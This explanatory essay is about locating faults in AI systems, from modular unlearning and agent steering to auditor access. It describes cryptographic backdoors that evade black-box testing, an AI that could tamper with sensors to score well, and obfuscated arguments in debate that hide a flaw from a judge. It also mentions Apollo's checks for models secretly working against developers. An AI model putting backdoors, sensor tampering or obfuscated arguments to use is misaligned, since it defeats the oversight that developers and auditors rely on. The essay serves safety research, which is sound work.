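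In the experiment with the scarcest labels, a simulated agent could walk to two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts. The overseer wanted it to go to diamonds but could label only 1% of the training data. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to confine the two behaviours to separate modules, and then steered the agent towards diamonds by ablating the ghost module. The agent could tell when a label was present, so a method that only rewarded good behaviour could have taught it to behave well only when it saw a label. Gradient routing did better than such methods. The environment was very simple, and the two behaviours were easy to define in advance.

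*Memorization Sinks* (2025) later found that this separation can worsen a model's performance. It tested a model in which repeated passages of text could change only one set of neurons, and all other text could change only the rest. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before the first set was removed. Removing that set did further harm, which grew as training went on, so the remaining neurons had evidently come to rely on it. The forest test divided the network less strictly, since ordinary stories could still change all of it, but Cloud and colleagues also had to retrain their model briefly to repair the damage from removing a region.

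*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) makes two changes that address these problems. It blocks updates to the weights but lets the error signal pass through to earlier layers, which disrupts training less. It also switches off the removable region while the model learns from ordinary text, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without it.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies similar rules to an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Training on hazardous text can change only the router and certain designated experts, and the router cannot send ordinary text to those experts. The original experts are trained only on ordinary text, and the researchers expect these experts to gradually lose their existing hazardous knowledge. If this works, the designated experts would have a known function, unlike the experts in Mixtral.

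All these methods require the developer to choose a behaviour before training or retraining. They could make a known risk easier to test and remove, but they would not have helped OpenAI locate the goblins, because nobody had thought to isolate them.

### Tracing an agent's unnecessary questions

Zavattari and colleagues start from failures that an overseer has noticed. They gave agents a list of three items and a short request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam. Some agents asked which item the user meant even when only one matched. The researchers treat each correction as a label for the moment when something inside the model went wrong.

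The corrections came from a fixed rule that imitated a human supervisor. People who judged the same cases without seeing the rule's verdicts agreed closely with them. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted, and only five of the 13 model families they considered did both. When the request was clear, four of the five still asked about 84% to 90% of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, asked 36% of the time.

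For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the internal values whether the model was about to ask rather than act. The classifier gave them a direction along which the values differed between asking and acting. Just before the model replied, they shifted the values along that direction by one of two amounts and checked whether it acted instead. The smaller shift moved the values to the average for cases in which the model acted. The larger one went past that average by the full distance between the asking and acting cases.

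| Model | Position in the network | Questions prevented by the smaller shift | Questions prevented by the larger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% of the way through | 20% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 75% | 100% |

Shifts in random directions prevented no questions at these positions. However, the researchers tried them only with the smaller-shift procedure, which moves the values very little in a random direction, so a large enough push in any direction might still work. In most of the models, the high success rates also depend on pushing the values beyond their usual level.

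Changing a decision by intervening at one point in a network does not prove that the fault is there. On gemma, the researchers found a second direction by comparing the model's internal values when told always to ask and when told never to ask. The smaller shift along that direction prevented all 76 questions, while the direction learned from the corrections prevented nine. The point they found may control the form of the reply more than the judgement behind it.

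The researchers used a second classifier to test whether the models had misunderstood the requests. In the four models that asked most often, the internal values correctly marked the request as clear even when the model went on to ask a question. The researchers altered this information in two of these models, which prevented at most one question. Training such a model to recognise ambiguity better would therefore target something that already works. When Phi-4 asked a question, by contrast, it was closer to treating the request as ambiguous.

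The researchers also used both classifiers on Qwen while it was running. They shifted the values only when the model seemed to know that the request was clear but was about to ask a question anyway. In three trials of 200 requests each, failures fell from 86–95 per trial to 16–24. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions made the overseer intervene more often in every trial.

Knowing where to intervene was a poor guide to which weights to retrain. On Qwen, retraining only the layers around the chosen position met all the researchers' criteria in all three trials. Retraining every layer on the same corrections failed each time, because the model also stopped asking some questions it needed to ask. On gemma, OLMo-3 and Mistral-Nemo, the restricted retraining failed, and on Phi-4 its results varied. Retraining every layer passed in nine of ten trials on these four models. Zavattari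 and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which method would work on a new model, and both failed. Shah and colleagues cite earlier research in which locating a fact in a language model did not necessarily help to edit it.

The first failure that Zavattari's team had planned to study came from the software around the models, not from their weights. Three models repeated questions that the user had already answered, at rates of 45% to 67%. The software had left each model's previous question out of its input, and when the researchers included it, the repetition disappeared.

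## Faults that tests of the whole system cannot locate

The agents that asked needless questions failed often and visibly, so researchers had plenty of failures to study. Other faults leave an overseer with much less evidence. Some are so rare or well hidden that no test triggers them. Others affect the results, but several explanations fit those results equally well. For example, people may know that a long chain of reasoning contains a wrong step without being able to tell which step it is.

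### Faults that no test triggers

Suppose a fault affects a share ε of all inputs, and an overseer tests the system on *n* random inputs. The chance that every test misses the fault is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, the overseer must bring this down to 0.05, which requires

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

A fault that affects one input in a million would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles 100 million requests daily. Finding it takes about three million tests, and these would produce only three failures on average, which is very little evidence for deciding which module is faulty.

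Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the cat application gets the breed wrong for 1% of hairless cats, and hairless cats appear in one photograph in 10,000. This error occurs in only one photograph in a million, but an engineer who tests only hairless cats needs about 300 photographs. The engineer must already suspect that the application has trouble with hairless cats, though. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside testers have to rely on rules of thumb to pick relevant inputs, and that such tests are unreliable for finding failures that the usual test sets do not cover.

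Someone who plants a fault on purpose can make it far harder to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly. The bank tests the classifier on applications it held back and finds it as accurate as the company promised.

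Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, which changes its output on inputs the trainer has secretly altered. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which cryptographers generally accept. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. Without the key, an overseer who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. Seeing some of the altered inputs would not enable the overseer to make new ones.

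That theorem covers only black-box access, so it does not apply to an overseer who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of model: models trained with random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. If the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even with the complete weights and training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and they do not cover the deep networks in common use.

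If the loan classifier were one module in a pipeline, a substitution test on ordinary applications would show no gain from replacing it. Replacing it with a classifier that the bank trained itself would still remove the backdoor, even if no one had detected it. Goldwasser and colleagues also consider neutralising a backdoor without replacing the classifier. Further training does not reliably work, because they can make their signature-based backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each application can work, but only if the bank knows a limit on how much the backdoor alters an input. Shah and colleagues removed a planted trigger from an image classifier, but they had examples of the trigger to work from.

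### One behaviour, two explanations

Even a fault that appears in every test may have no unique location. Let *A* be the first module of a pipeline and *B* the second, so that the whole system computes *B*∘*A*, meaning *A* followed by *B*. Let *T* be any invertible way of re-expressing *A*'s output, such as a change of units, and let *T*⁻¹ be the change back. Then

(*B*∘*T*⁻¹)∘(*T*∘*A*) = *B*∘(*T*⁻¹∘*T*)∘*A* = *B*∘*A*.

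The pair *T*∘*A* and *B*∘*T*⁻¹ therefore gives the same final output as *A* and *B* on every input, so no number of end-to-end tests can show which pair the system contains.

In a hypothetical car, a sensor module measures the distance to an obstacle and a braking module acts on it. When an obstacle is 30 metres away, the sensor module sends the number 30, but the braking module treats it as feet, so the car brakes much too hard.

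| Sensor module sends | Braking module expects | Distance the car acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (metres) | Feet | 9 metres |
| 98 (feet) | Feet | 30 metres |
| 30 (metres) | Metres | 30 metres |
| 98 (feet) | Metres | 98 metres |

Suppose a car's sensor module reports distance in metres, but its braking module expects feet. Changing either module to match the other fixes the car, so each is a but-for cause of the fault. Changing both makes the car brake too late. The sensor module is at fault if the designers agreed on feet, and the braking module is at fault if they agreed on metres. A substitution test cannot show which module is at fault, because before running it the engineer has to decide whether the correct reference output for an obstacle 30 metres away is 30 or 98.

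The arithmetic circuit had the same ambiguity between a faulty multiplier and a faulty adder. Measuring the value between them could show which was faulty only because a specification gave the correct value. The captioning pipeline had a weaker but useful standard, since its detector passed on English words that crowdworkers could correct. Modules that learn together may instead exchange numbers whose meaning nobody chose, so an engineer has no correct value to substitute by hand.

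Some conclusions hold even when the units change. Suppose the braking module receives only the sensor module's number, neither module behaves randomly, and the car brakes differently for red and blue obstacles at the same distance. The sensor module must then be sending different numbers for the two colours. This is true in feet or metres, because an invertible change never turns two different numbers into one. Black-box tests can locate this fault only because the engineer knows how the modules connect and that colour should not affect the measured distance.

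Reading a model's internals may not always be enough to choose between explanations either. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), takes up this question, with the Fermat test for prime numbers as its main example. The test multiplies together *n* copies of a random number *a* smaller than *n*, then divides the result by *n*. The number *n* passes if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, whatever the choice of *a*. Someone who knew only this test could follow every step of the calculation for a large number and still not know whether it had passed because it was prime or because it was one of these exceptions.

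ARC is concerned about an AI system that chooses plans by predicting what sensors will show. A plan may score well because it leads to a good outcome or because it tampers with the sensors. The end-to-end score is the sensor readings, so it cannot distinguish the two. ARC hopes that different mechanisms always leave a difference in the model's calculations that an efficient method could detect. It knows of no clear counterexample. Better tests than Fermat's do separate primes from numbers like 561, but mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had the better ones. The post gives about a 20% chance that some precise version of the hope is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

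### Teams that cover for a faulty member

Masking adds to the ambiguity because teams of agents can make up for a weak member, much as later layers of a language model can make up for an ablation. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, maths problems, translation and judging texts.

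The last column below shows how many runs are needed with and without the fault for an 80% chance of detecting the loss. It uses the earlier formula for comparing two prompts and assumes that the team normally succeeds 70% of the time. Losses are in percentage points.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% | 65 |
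| Flat | All exchange messages with one another | 10.5% | 320 |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5% | 1,140 |

The hierarchical team is the most robust, so its faulty member is the hardest to notice from the score. Huang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. If so, having several agents do the same job may matter more than the hierarchy. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code, and no other agent supplied an alternative. The choice of tasks may also account for part of the difference in robustness. The linear and flat groups each included a system that did only programming, where faults did the most damage, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

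In some settings the inserted errors improved the results, by up to 12.1% for a team of agents that judged texts by debating. A developer who ranked agents by their effect on the score would rate the faulty agent as helpful.

Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the more vulnerable systems by encouraging agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector that corrects messages. These measures would make the fault even harder to see in the final score, but if the inspector logged its corrections, the developer would have direct evidence of which agent needed them.

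### A chain with one bad link

Suppose an AI system defends a conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. Each step is 99% likely to be sound, independently of the others, and the conclusion depends on all of them. The chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An overseer should therefore distrust the argument, even though they should believe each step taken alone. If the overseer learns that the argument has a flaw, the chance that any particular step is bad rises only from 1% to about 1.6%.

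If exactly one step in a hundred-step argument is bad, checking ten steps at random finds it one time in ten. Repeated halving, which worked for the chain of inverters, needs a midpoint value that someone can check. Restarting a failed agent run needs a final test that can distinguish success from failure. An argument about a question that nobody can check independently has neither a checkable midpoint value nor a final test.

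This problem arose in research on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems defend opposing answers, and each round narrows the dispute to one smaller claim until a person can judge it. In theory, an honest debater wins by narrowing the dispute to the flaw in the opponent's argument. However, *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. The paper calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

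Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Dividing the ranges further does not help, because nearly every small range contains no factor.

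The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about an honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong without knowing which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and a vague objection, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would make a debate fail, since the honest side could explain why factoring is harder than checking a proof. They were more worried by the physics questions in their experiments, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if its conclusion would still hold with a few flawed steps.

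### Making an unlocated flaw count

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by changing the opponent's task. One system, the prover, defends an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover breaks its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
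3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

The prover earns reward when it correctly says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and it earns more for larger errors. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1, and a second round of the same tactic reduces the error to at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

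Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer who suspects a bug but cannot find it can reasonably ask the programmer for tests that show the code works. The protocol similarly requires the prover to give an argument that remains convincing when the estimator is unsure about individual steps. Like the original debate, it does not locate the bad step.

The paper proves two guarantees, with different conditions. An honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low reward on average, using a limited amount of extra computation. This holds even if the prover's subclaims are impossible for either side to resolve. An honest prover can secure a higher reward against any estimator, but only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then

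Pr(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, since a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make some step fail every time.

A correct but delicate argument can therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from a false one. The protocol also takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims at each stage. For a chain in which every link must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the guarantee does not reduce the work.

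The number of subclaims at each stage must also stay small, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two and about a billion for ten. These results are all theoretical, and a July 2026 version of the paper changed the definition of stability after three of its authors found an error in the main theorem.

### Testing from outside or looking inside

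These limits matter to the dispute over how much access an outside auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box tests work whatever the system contains, and they measure its behaviour directly instead of relying on documents that describe it. They also carry fewer risks than deeper access, which might leak a company's designs or let someone copy its model. Queries are cheap and easy to repeat. When a classifier wrongly refuses someone a loan, the refusal harms that person whichever module caused it.

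Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. For example, if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, an outside tester may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The difference matters if the developer later changes the filter. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

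With internal access, auditors can use the model's calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, instead of relying on random tests. They can also retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data, code and internal test results as well, because these can reveal where a problem came from. The goblin habit supports their view, since OpenAI needed its training records to trace the habit to a reward.

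Outside tests have difficulty even with behaviour, which is what they measure best. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that a system has more sources of variation than a model, and several agents have more still.

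Casper and colleagues suggest guarding against leaks with practices from other industries. Auditors could run analyses remotely without copying the weights, work in secure rooms on the company's premises, or accept legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors. These safeguards cost more than sending queries, and internal access does not guarantee a diagnosis. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting networks are still imperfect. Even an auditor with all the weights would miss a backdoor of the stronger kind.

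Black-box tests are a sensible first step for checking whether a system often does harm. They are usually not enough to show which part caused the harm or whether a repair fixed the cause.

### What outside evaluators could see by late 2026

Evaluators' access to the leading companies grew quickly over about a year. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and let it submit written questions and interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations.

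In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the outside evaluator METR company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Without the architecture, METR could find it harder to trace a fault to a particular part of a network. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Other evaluators had less access. SecureBio, which reviews risks from biological weapons, was in the lowest of three tiers and needed approval to publish.

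In a report of 5 November, METR concluded after about 11 weeks of study that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. He also said that this review was separate from the new arrangement for evaluators inside the company.

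The companies still chose their evaluators and set the terms. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already had a business partnership with the company and would be paid for its evaluation work. METR takes no payment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

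OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

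Apollo will send a team of six for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire's task comes closest to searching for a faulty part, since its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training to help OpenAI debug them.
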